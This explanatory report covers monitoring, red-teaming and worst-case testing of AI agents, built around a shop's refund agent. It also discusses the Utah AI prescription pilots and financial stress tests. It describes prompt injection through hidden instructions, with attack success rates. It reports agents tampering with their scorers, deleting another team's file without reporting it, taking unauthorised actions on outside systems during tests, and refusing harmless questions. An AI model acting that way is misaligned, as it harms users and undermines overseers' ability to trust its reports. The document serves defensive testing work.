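The "define" stage took place months before the alert. The customer-service manager decided what counts as a wrong refusal, because engineers rarely know all the exceptions in a returns policy. An engineer then turned that decision into a question for an LLM judge, and the manager and engineer chose a baseline and a threshold together. To do this, they needed the current policy, some conversations that people had already graded, and an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. Teams often go wrong by accepting a tool's default settings, which may catch technical changes but miss customers who can't get their money back. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 19 report difficulty choosing between competing aims such as wide coverage and low cost, more than report any other difficulty at this stage.

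To observe the agent, engineers record each customer's message, the documents the search returned, the agent's reply and any payment. They need to store these under one identifier. If they keep the reply but not the documents, which is a common mistake, the kettle refusal would look like a model error, and they might spend days rewording the model's instructions. The logs also contain names and addresses, so someone has to decide who may read them and for how long.

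The judge detects the mistaken refusal automatically by comparing it with the returns policy, and gives it a high score. This works only because the judge has its own copy of the policy. If it used the agent's search tool, it would also read the 14-day version and approve the refusal.

The software then notifies a named person on duty. The alert should include the conversation, its trace and any recent changes to the system. By noon the same fault has produced 20 alerts. If they arrive separately, staff may spend the day reopening refunds one at a time without noticing that all 20 refusals quote the same old file. Naveed and colleagues list merging related alerts as an unsolved problem. They also report that badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that engineers stop reacting to them.

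In the analysis stage, a reviewer confirms that the refusal was wrong and an engineer looks for the cause. She finds last year's policy in the trace. When she replays the conversation with the current policy, the agent grants the refund. A search for other conversations that used the old file finds 40 since midnight. Practitioners have the most trouble with analysis. Of the 94 sources, 31 report difficulty in tracing a fault through connected components, and 30 report unclear responsibilities or missing skills. In this case the website team runs the search and the customer-service team runs the agent, so each might assume the other is dealing with the problem. An engineer in a hurry might add "the limit is 30 days" to the agent's instructions. That would fix the kettle case, but the search would still return last year's warranty terms.

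Finally, someone with the authority to change the system has to respond, using a list of measures agreed in advance because a fault may appear at any hour. Naveed and colleagues found that most responses in the literature automatically block output that breaks a rule or automatically retrain the model. Both usually follow a preset trigger, whatever caused the fault, and neither would have repaired the shop's search.

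### Setting the threshold

The judge scores every conversation, and the team has checked against human grades how often each score corresponds to a real failure. Call that share p. When a reviewer reads a harmless conversation, the shop loses F, the cost of the reviewer's time. When nobody reads a conversation that contains a failure, the shop loses M, the extra cost of a failure that staff miss compared with one they catch. A review is worth its cost when

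p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a false alarm costs £4 and a missed failure £76. The threshold is then 4/80, so staff should read any conversation with more than a 5% chance of containing a failure. On a day with 1,600 conversations, the scores might look like this:

| Share that are real failures | Conversations | Failures | Net gain from reading them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | £720 |
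| 20% | 40 | 8 | £480 |
| 7.5% | 120 | 9 | £240 |
| 2% | 300 | 6 | −£720 |
| 0.1% | 1,120 | 1 | −£4,400 |

The first three rows are worth reading. They contain 180 conversations and 27 of the day's 34 failures. But if the shop has only one reviewer, who can read 60 conversations a day, she will get through only the first two rows and catch 18 failures. The shop should raise the threshold so that only those rows reach her. If it leaves the threshold at 5%, her backlog will grow by 120 conversations a day, and after a week each new alert will wait two weeks for an answer. According to the table, hiring two more reviewers would gain the shop £240 a day after their pay. Finding them may be hard, since Rao and colleagues list hiring staff who are ready to work with AI among the general obstacles to monitoring.

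A single threshold can't cover every kind of failure. For a failure that costs £4,000, such as a large refund paid to a thief, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.1%. Few shops could read that many conversations, so a fixed rule that stops such payments is better.

Thresholds also need maintenance. Naveed and colleagues recommend using past data only to set a provisional threshold, and only after checking that the data still resemble current conditions. The team should then test the threshold on a later period and adjust it as reviewers confirm or dismiss alerts. Naveed and colleagues also advise reviewing a sample of conversations that the monitor did not flag. Without that sample, the team sees only the false alarms and not the misses, so it will tend to keep raising the threshold.

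### Choosing a response

The shop has six main ways to respond to a confirmed failure:

| Response | When it is right | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | A rule or classifier can recognise the harm, and no answer is better than a bad one | It stops legitimate requests, and attackers rephrase until something gets through |
| Restrict a function | One function causes the harm and the rest works | Customers learn what the agent can no longer do and exploit it |
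| Hand cases to a person | The cases need judgment and are few enough for the staff | Queues grow, and tired staff approve whatever the agent suggested |
| Roll back | The harm began with a known change, and the earlier version still exists | Old faults return, including security holes fixed since |
| Retrain | The model learned the wrong thing or the world has changed, and good labels exist | It takes time, may create new faults and can feed a self-reinforcing loop |
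| Withdraw the system | The harm is grave and nothing milder reliably stops it | People who relied on the service lose it, perhaps with no staff left to replace it |

The first step is usually to limit the damage, which doesn't require knowing the cause. In the kettle case, the shop could stop the agent from refusing refunds and send those cases to staff. But one reviewer who can read 60 conversations a day won't keep up if the agent refuses 160 customers. The shop could send her only the refusals that mention a deadline, perhaps 50 a day. It should not let the agent approve every request in the meantime, because word of that would spread quickly.

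Once the engineer has found the cause, the shop can roll back the search index to Monday's version. Rolling back or retraining the model would not help, because it correctly read the document it received. With GPT-4o in 2025, by contrast, the fault was in the model itself, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. A shop that rents its model may not have that option if the provider has retired the old version.

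The repair also has to reach the people whom the fault harmed. The shop should write to the 40 customers it wrongly refused, because few of them will ask twice. (Some failures also have to be reported to the authorities.)

Naveed and colleagues want the field to build a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause and its severity with a suitable response. Software would at first only recommend a response, later carry it out after a person approves it, and act alone only once its choices have proved correct. This order is sensible because an automatic response can do harm. For example, if the monitor's judge breaks after an update and flags every conversation, an automatic rule might shut down an agent that works well.

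They also propose checking, after the response, whether the problem went away, how long recovery took, whether the fault came back and whether anything else got worse. For the kettle fault, the shop could compare Wednesday's share of wrong refusals with the previous week's, and check that the restored index hasn't lost any documents added on Monday.

### Turning the failure into a test

The shop should also keep the kettle conversation as a regression test, so that the same fault cannot return unnoticed. An engineer can build one as follows:

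1. Save the customer's request, the order date and the state of the order, and replace personal details with invented ones.
2. Write down the correct result, here a refund for the price of the kettle. A program should check the shop's database for it, because the agent may word its reply differently each time.
3. Run the test on the faulty version to confirm that it fails, and on the repaired version to confirm that it passes.
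4. Add close variants, such as returns on days 14, 15, 30 and 31, and different ways of asking.
5. Rerun the whole set after every change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents.

The test has to use the real search. If the engineer pastes the correct policy into the test, the agent will pass even when the index is wrong.

Each test needs more than one run because the agent's answers vary. If a fault shows up in 30% of attempts, five runs will all pass about 17% of the time (0.7^5), and ten runs about 3% of the time.

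Regression tests go out of date. If the shop extends its limit to 60 days, the day-31 test will still require a refusal, which will now be wrong, so someone has to be responsible for updating the tests when the policy changes. Passing every test also shows only that known faults have not come back. If developers train the agent on the test conversations, passing doesn't show even that, because the agent may have learned those cases and still fail on similar ones.

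Naveed and colleagues suggest testing monitors on past incidents or on faults that engineers introduce on purpose. To test its monitor on this incident, the shop could put the 14-day policy into a copy of its system and measure how long the alert takes to arrive. Naveed and colleagues also advise reviewing baselines and thresholds whenever the system changes, since an alarm tuned to the old agent may be wrong for the new one.

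### Releasing the repair in stages

The shop should restore Monday's index at once. The permanent repair, a new indexing job that leaves out expired documents, can wait for a staged release. The shop might first run the new version on real messages without sending its replies. This "shadow" stage risks no customer's money, but it can't show how customers would have reacted. The new version might then serve 1% of customers, then 10%, 50% and finally everyone. Before starting, the shop should decide how many cases each stage needs and which results would stop the release.

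At each stage the shop should randomly assign customers to the old or new version and compare the two over the same days. If it compared the new version with last month's results instead, it could mistake the Christmas rush for an effect of the repair.

A small first stage protects customers, but the shop learns slowly from it. At 1% of traffic, the new version handles 16 conversations a day. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 would appear about once every six days, so a release that expands after two days without a failure has barely been tested. Staged release also depends on someone recognising the failures. In 2025, Anthropic released changes to a small group first, but the faults that degraded Claude still reached many users.

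### How many clean cases are enough

If a system fails at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If n conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. After 300 clean conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%. At any higher rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

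One failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a record with no failures gives a bound of about 6/n. And the cases have to resemble future ones, so 300 simple returns in March reveal little about disputed returns in January.

Reviewers can do less once the bound falls below a failure rate the organisation accepted in advance. For a shop that risks sending a wrong but reversible refusal, a bound of 1% may be low enough to check replies after they go out instead of approving them beforehand. The shop should always keep reading a random sample, because the clean record describes only the past, and it should return to full review after any major change. Since a provider can change its model without notice, an unexplained shift in the agent's behaviour should count as a major change.

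### Two pilots in Utah

Utah is loosening review in this way for AI that prescribes medicine. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), it has three stages:

| Stage | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
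| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a failure, it could be as high as about 0.6%. The evidence about harm to patients is a little weaker than the 0.6% figure suggests, because physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage, so only the patients after the first 100 test what happens when the AI prescribes directly. If the limit of 500 includes the first 100, that leaves 400 patients, and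 the rate of harm could be as high as 0.75% even if none of them is harmed.

The pilot can pass with five disagreements in 100 cases, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept a prescription that she would not have written herself. A patient who joins in the last week of a stage has only days to develop side effects before it ends.

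Whether these rates are acceptable depends on the harm. The company calls acne treatment low risk, and a 3% rate of second-best creams would probably trouble nobody, but a 0.6% rate of serious reactions would affect six patients in a thousand. The random sample in the third stage is a strength of the design, but it is small. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. The physicians would then depend on patients to notice and report side effects.

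The state depends heavily on the company's own monitoring. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for 12 months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring but also provides for state-vetted auditors, who can check the results using data without patients' names.

Another Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic since January 2026, renews prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 after it. If they find no errors, the bounds for each group would be about 1.2% after the first stage and 0.24% after the second. Counting each group separately is wise, because a good record with blood-pressure pills is no evidence about asthma inhalers. After those reviews, the AI calls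 a clinician only when its own rules require it. A mistake that the rules don't cover would therefore go unreviewed, whereas Nolla's random sample has at least some chance of finding it.

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests from January to September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Even if none of the completed renewals caused harm and all were for one group of medicines, the true rate of harm could still be 0.5% or slightly more.

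The pilot has also produced a dispute about who may stop it. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reported in July that Utah's medical licensing board wants it halted. The board argues that it is best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's AI office refused to suspend the pilot and found that it was "operating safely at the standard of care". An organisation that plans for withdrawal should decide before launch who can order it and on what evidence.

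### What the evidence supports

The literature offers little proof that monitoring leads to successful corrections. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model's path from input to output, the agent's steps, the servers, and the business that uses the results. None of their 94 sources covers monitoring of all five layers, and only eight cover four. The kettle fault began in data preparation, appeared in the agent's reply and cost customers money, so a tool that monitored only one or two layers might have shown the symptom without the cause.

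Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, only nine report testing it in live production, and another 24 report testing it offline or in controlled settings. The other 45 offer no formal evaluation and are mostly vendors' websites. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise says it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs. These figures show that people buy the tools, but not how many failures the tools catch. Sentry's claim that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster is more useful to a buyer, but it also comes without a formal evaluation. The evidence is weakest for generative AI systems like the refund agent, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

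Where evaluations exist, they mostly measure technical results such as detection accuracy and speed. Few measure whether staff made better decisions or customers suffered less harm. Offline tests can show that a detector recognises a known fault, but they don't include delayed labels, several faults at once or a reviewer with 180 alerts to read.

The evidence is too weak to support a general claim that monitoring makes AI systems safe. A credible claim has to specify the failure, the share of cases the monitor caught, the delay, the number of false alarms and what happened after the alert. The lack of evaluations doesn't show that monitoring fails, however. Companies may have unpublished test results, and the review left out methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so it doesn't cover all laboratory research.

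A buyer can produce some of this evidence without waiting for researchers. The shop could plant 20 different faults, such as an old policy, a broken payment tool and a skipped identity check, in a copy of its system and have its usual staff respond to the alerts. Even if they found and repaired all 20, by the same formula they could still miss up to about 14% of similar faults.

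## How organisations run worst-case tests

Planting known faults in a copy of the system tests whether staff would notice them, but it can't reveal faults nobody has thought of. Organisations need worst-case testing to find those. People use "worst case" in four senses, and a team that tests for only one can miss the other three.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

| Worst case | Example for the refund agent | How to look for it |
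|---|---|---|
| Worst input | A message that makes it refund a stranger's order | Testers try to cause the harm on purpose |
| Worst-served group | Customers over 55, if it often refuses their valid claims | Recruit enough people from each group to measure it separately |
| Worst of many runs | A return that it handles correctly 99 times and wrongly once | Repeat each case and vary the wording |
| Worst operating conditions | The payment tool fails halfway through a refund | Break parts of the system, first singly and then together |

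Average performance is a poor guide to the worst case, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one ordinary message in ten million would make a shop's AI agent pay out money wrongly. At 50,000 messages a month, the shop would expect one about every 17 years, but a thief who discovers such a message could send it a hundred times in one night.

High average accuracy can also hide poor results for a small group. If the agent is right 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of customers and 97% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 95%. Among 10,000 customers, the small group has 500 members and gets 200 of the 485 errors. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen customers would include only about 50 people from that group, enough to estimate their accuracy to within about 14 percentage points. To get within five points,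 the shop needs about 370 people from the group, so it has to recruit them deliberately.

Small error rates also add up over many runs. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure (0.99 to the power of 100). To have a 95% chance, it could fail only about once in 1,950 runs.

Operating conditions matter because release tests usually assume that everything around the model works. If the payment tool sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will pay twice. If a corrupted order record gives a price in pence that the agent reads as pounds, a £40 refund becomes £4,000. The provider may also replace the model overnight. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled a failing tool well, but a tool that reports an error should be easier to handle than one that succeeds without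 confirming it. A system with ten components has ten possible single failures and 45 pairs. The shop can test all ten single failures and the pairs likely to occur together, such as failures of two tools on the same server.

Fixing one kind of worst case can make another worse. If testers trick the agent into refunding strangers, the shop might demand a photo of an ID before every refund. This would stop many thieves, but some older customers would give up on money they are owed.

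### How consistent current models are

The broadest recent evidence on repeated runs comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). It gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, and the four questions in each family test the same skill with different names, wording or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

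Their strictest score extends pass^k from single questions to families of four. For each question, they calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the model's six are all correct, and then multiply the four chances. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. That is 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four answers from six avoid the wrong one, so the fourth question scores 1/3. The other three questions each score 1, so the family also scores 1/3.

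The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 of those points.

These scores are still much higher than they would be if a model's errors were independent across attempts, because the errors concentrate on particular questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time, so with independent errors it would have scored about 49% (0.956 to the power of 16), but it scored 80.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of at least one correct answer in four and a 97.5% chance of four correct answers, so it got nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came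 from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes.

Failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, not far above the 77.4% it would have scored if the four questions had been unrelated. Testers therefore learn more from new wordings than from repeats. If the shop can do 20 runs for one type of return, testing five wordings four times each will usually reveal more than testing one wording 20 times. The 37% figure applies to 100 different returns. If the same return comes up 100 times, the agent may well get it right every time or wrong every time.

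About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues found that hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause of error. This matters to a shop whose agent looks at photographs of damaged goods, because a customer might send a picture of a box of glasses in which some of the broken ones are partly hidden. Letting the model reason for longer doesn't help much with images. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks, compared with a fall from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. The shop would do better to have staff check the photographs in expensive claims.

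While writing the questions, the researchers kept only those that at least one model failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. The questions are also only relatively simple. People working without calculators answered 90.8% of the original ones correctly, below the best models, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. A Gemini model graded the answers, but OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards Gemini models.

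### Testing the refund agent

The shop should begin with the harm it wants to prevent. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend this order from their work at Microsoft, because testers who start from possible harms are more likely to find problems that matter in real use than testers who start from a list of attacks. Staff from customer service, fraud prevention and the legal department might agree on these unacceptable outcomes:

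- Money goes to someone other than the buyer.
- The agent refunds the same order twice.
- A customer sees another customer's name, address or orders.
- The agent refuses a refund that the law or the shop's policy requires.
- The agent changes or cancels an order that nobody asked it to touch.

Each item describes a result that a program or a reviewer can check. A vague item such as "the agent behaves badly" would lead to arguments after the test about whether it had happened.

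The team then works backwards from each outcome. Money could reach the wrong person because the agent skips the identity check, because the check accepts weak evidence, or because the payment tool sends money to any account the agent enters. The shop can prevent the last of these before testing starts by making the tool pay only to the card the buyer used.

The team also decides whom the testers should imitate. Some should play thieves and others ordinary customers who are confused, angry or in a hurry. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

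### Building a safe copy

Next, engineers make an isolated copy of the whole system, including its instructions, document search, order database, payment tool and filters. They fill it with invented customers and pretend money. The copy should have no passwords to live systems and no internet access except to the provider's model, which the shop rents and can't copy. The tests themselves can do harm. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that in 2026, models under evaluation reached real outside systems and took unauthorised actions there.

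The test settings have to match those in live use. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest reasoning effort and 35.3% at low effort. If an organisation tests an agent at high effort but runs it at low effort to save money, the results no longer apply. Engineers can check that the test copy matches the live system by replaying some past conversations and comparing the outcomes.

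Testing only the model would miss many weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers found an outdated component in a video-processing application. An attacker could have used a specially made file to gain access to internal systems, although nothing was wrong with the AI model. A shop that lets customers upload videos of faulty goods could have the same problem.

### Attacking and stressing it

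People and programs then try to produce each outcome on the list. Programs can run many more tests than people can. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT, for example, generates variations of a request, sends them and scores the replies, which also helps testers estimate how often a particular failure recurs. People are better at deciding what to try next and at judging replies that depend on context. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models adequate for scoring simple matters such as hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

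Testers need to attack through every route by which outsiders' text reaches the agent. A thief can try to persuade the agent in the chat or hide instructions in a document it will read later, such as a delivery note. Language models often have trouble telling their operator's instructions from text they are only supposed to read.

Other members of the team cover the remaining meanings of "worst case". They recruit customers from groups that the agent may serve badly, and repeat and reword ordinary return requests. They also switch off the payment tool, delay its replies, load last year's policy and swap in another version of the model. For each fault, they record whether the agent stopped safely, asked for help or carried on with wrong information.

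### Grading and fixing what they find

The team reruns each failure to see how easily it recurs, and then grades its severity:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Harm that the shop can't limit or undo | A way to read any customer's address | Keep the agent offline until a retest succeeds |
| Serious | A large or repeatable loss, or a breach of customers' rights | A refund of £30 to a stranger | Fix before release |
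| Moderate | Harm to one customer that staff can reverse | A wrong refusal | Fix in the next version |
| Minor | No real harm | The wrong product name in a reply | Record it |

The grade for each finding should reflect the harm it could cause in live use, which may be much worse than the harm in the test. A single £30 refund is a small loss, but a thief who repeats it 1,000 times takes £30,000. Two people should grade each finding independently.

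At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams fix them. A good fix makes the bad outcome impossible, or at least limits it, whatever the model writes. For example, if the payment tool blocks a second refund on the same order, no message can get the agent to issue one. Rewording the agent's instructions is easier but gives weaker protection. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming a language model that reads untrusted text can produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given.

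The recommended aim is to make an attack take more effort than it's worth, because perfect security isn't realistic. If a trick takes 40 hours to develop and a shop's limits stop the thief after £50, few thieves will bother.

### Retesting

After a fix, testers repeat the original attack many times, because an attack that worked only occasionally can fail several times in a row by chance. A tester who hasn't seen the fix should also try variations of the attack. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when one of the top 12 models gave any wrong answer in a family of four related questions, the errors were usually confined to one question, so success on three related cases is weak evidence about a fourth. The team should also test ordinary requests, because a fix that blocks attacks may block legitimate requests too.

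Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair to make its Phi-3 language models safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks, which is another reason to run further rounds. They don't set a schedule or a stopping rule, so the shop needs its own. It might stop when two experienced testers have each tested for five days without finding a critical or serious problem.

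It also needs to decide in advance which changes start a new round:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or an unexplained change in behaviour | Everything |
| A new tool, a new permission or a higher refund limit | Every outcome that the change could cause or worsen |
| A new source of text that outsiders can write, such as product reviews | Attacks through that source |
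| Different instructions, filters or reasoning effort | Known failures, variations on them and a sample of ordinary requests |
| A new country, language or type of customer | The groups concerned, and attacks in the new language |
| A real incident, a near miss or a newly published type of attack | The same weakness throughout the system |
| Six months without any of these | A shorter round with new testers |

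The last row is there because attackers keep learning even when the system stays the same. Some laws also require worst-case tests and may set stricter timetables.

### What red teams have found

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Simple attacks often worked as well as those based on calculations inside the model, and sometimes better. In one operation, the testers found a model's image input much easier to attack than its text input. The team's account includes eight lessons and five cases, but not the number of products that failed or repairs that lasted. Its practical advice is useful because it comes from people with unusual experience, but a shop can't use the account to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail.

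In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public competition to attack agents built on 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated settings. The agents had rules to follow and simulated tools, and participants tried to make them leak private information, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants made every model break its rules in every kind of task they targeted.

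The success rate depends on what one counts. It was about 3.4% per attempt but 12.7% per session, in which a participant could try several times. The route also mattered:

| Target | Direct attacks in the chat | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for a shop whose agent can move money. Participants chose where and how to attack, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But the gap is large enough that any test of such an agent should include hidden instructions.

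The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With a single query, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of task types. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These figures measure resistance to attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

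In a competition that ended on 27 November 2026, listed on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attack attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The 2025 rate was 3.4%, but the tasks and models were different, so the two figures don't show a trend. Success rates against the 2026 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

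### Using published scores to choose a model

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that publishes results from 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

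Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The published figure is the average over the scenarios, so a high rate of cheating in one scenario may not be visible. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A shop should therefore look for the scenario most like its own use. The scores also have wide margins. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among models with similar scores means little. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is far too large to be explained by these margins.

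A model's ranking depends on the type of failure being tested. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. For an agent that reads customers' documents, resisting hidden instructions may matter more than not cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

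These scores can help the shop choose which models are worth testing, but they don't replace a test of the shop's own system, because the shop adds its own tools, rules and data.

### What a clean result is worth

A red team can show that a failure exists, but not how often customers would encounter it. Finding no failures does not prove that the system is safe, either. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of exposing a flaw, a team that makes 100 attempts will miss it about 74% of the time, and a team that makes 1,000 will miss it about 5% of the time.

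The testers' skill matters as much as the number of attempts. In the November 2026 competition, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. A shop that hired three participants at random would have about a 40% chance of choosing three who had never succeeded. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have tried only briefly, but testers from an outside firm can also do that.

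A report on a clean test should state the model version, how many people took part, what experience they had, how long they worked, how many attempts they made, and which routes and settings they tried. The 3/n rule for clean records doesn't apply to attackers, because their messages aren't a random sample and they learn from each failure. A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

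*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research, and concluded that organisations often left the scope and purpose of red teaming unclear. On that basis, it argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. The objection applies to a firm that announces a red-team exercise but publishes nothing about its design. It applies much less when testers list the unacceptable outcomes in advance, report their effort and retest after repairs.

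### Stress tests in finance

Banks have long tested for the worst operating conditions. In a stress test, a regulator describes a severe but plausible event, such as a deep recession, and each bank calculates its losses. The regulator doesn't need to know how likely the event is. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital and needs at least £6 billion. It passes if the recession would cost it no more than £4 billion.

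A shop can use the same method, without attacking anything, by asking what would happen if its model provider were offline for a day in December. If it has 1,600 conversations a day and each staff member can handle 60, it would need 27 people. If it has only five, it has found a weakness.

AI adds the risk that many firms will make the same mistake at once, which tests at a single firm can't reveal. Suppose ten firms use trading agents, each with a 1% chance on a given day of wrongly deciding to sell. If the agents are independent, the chance that all ten sell together is negligible. If they all rely on the same model and react in the same way, it could be as high as 1%. The 2025 red-teaming competition gives this concern some support, because attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially models from the same developer.

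In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to start running AI-specific cyber and market stress tests. The tests would help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Neither regulator was running such tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee accused them of a "wait and see" approach. It also asked the FCA to explain, before the end of 2026, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for.

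The Bank rejected the criticism in a letter to the committee's chair on 1 April from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee published the letter two weeks later, along with replies from the Treasury and the FCA (Regulation Tomorrow (2026), *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations, focusing on "herding", where many firms make the same move at once. It is also working with regulators abroad on how AI agents might affect trading.

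The Bank's response addresses the charge of inaction better than the request for stress tests. A central bank simulation can show how a market might behave if many agents sold together, which no single firm could discover. But it doesn't test the agents that firms run, and its results depend on assumptions about how those agents would react. To make the assumptions realistic, the Bank would need to know which firms rely on the same models and see how those models behave when prices fall sharply.

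## Forecasting how often failures will occur

An AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how often it will fail, because even a tiny failure rate can harm many people when the model is heavily used. A bank, by contrast, can run a stress test without knowing how likely the recession it simulates is.

If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times a day, it will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some days have none and others have several. Over a week, the chance is 99.9%. A shop whose refund agent handles 50,000 conversations a month should expect one such failure every 20 months, so it might reasonably ignore a failure rate that its model's provider can't.

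An ordinary release test would almost certainly miss such a failure. The developer would need about three million test questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts a new model's behaviour from conversations that people had with its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

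1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. Software first removes names and account details.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in place of the one the old model gave.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
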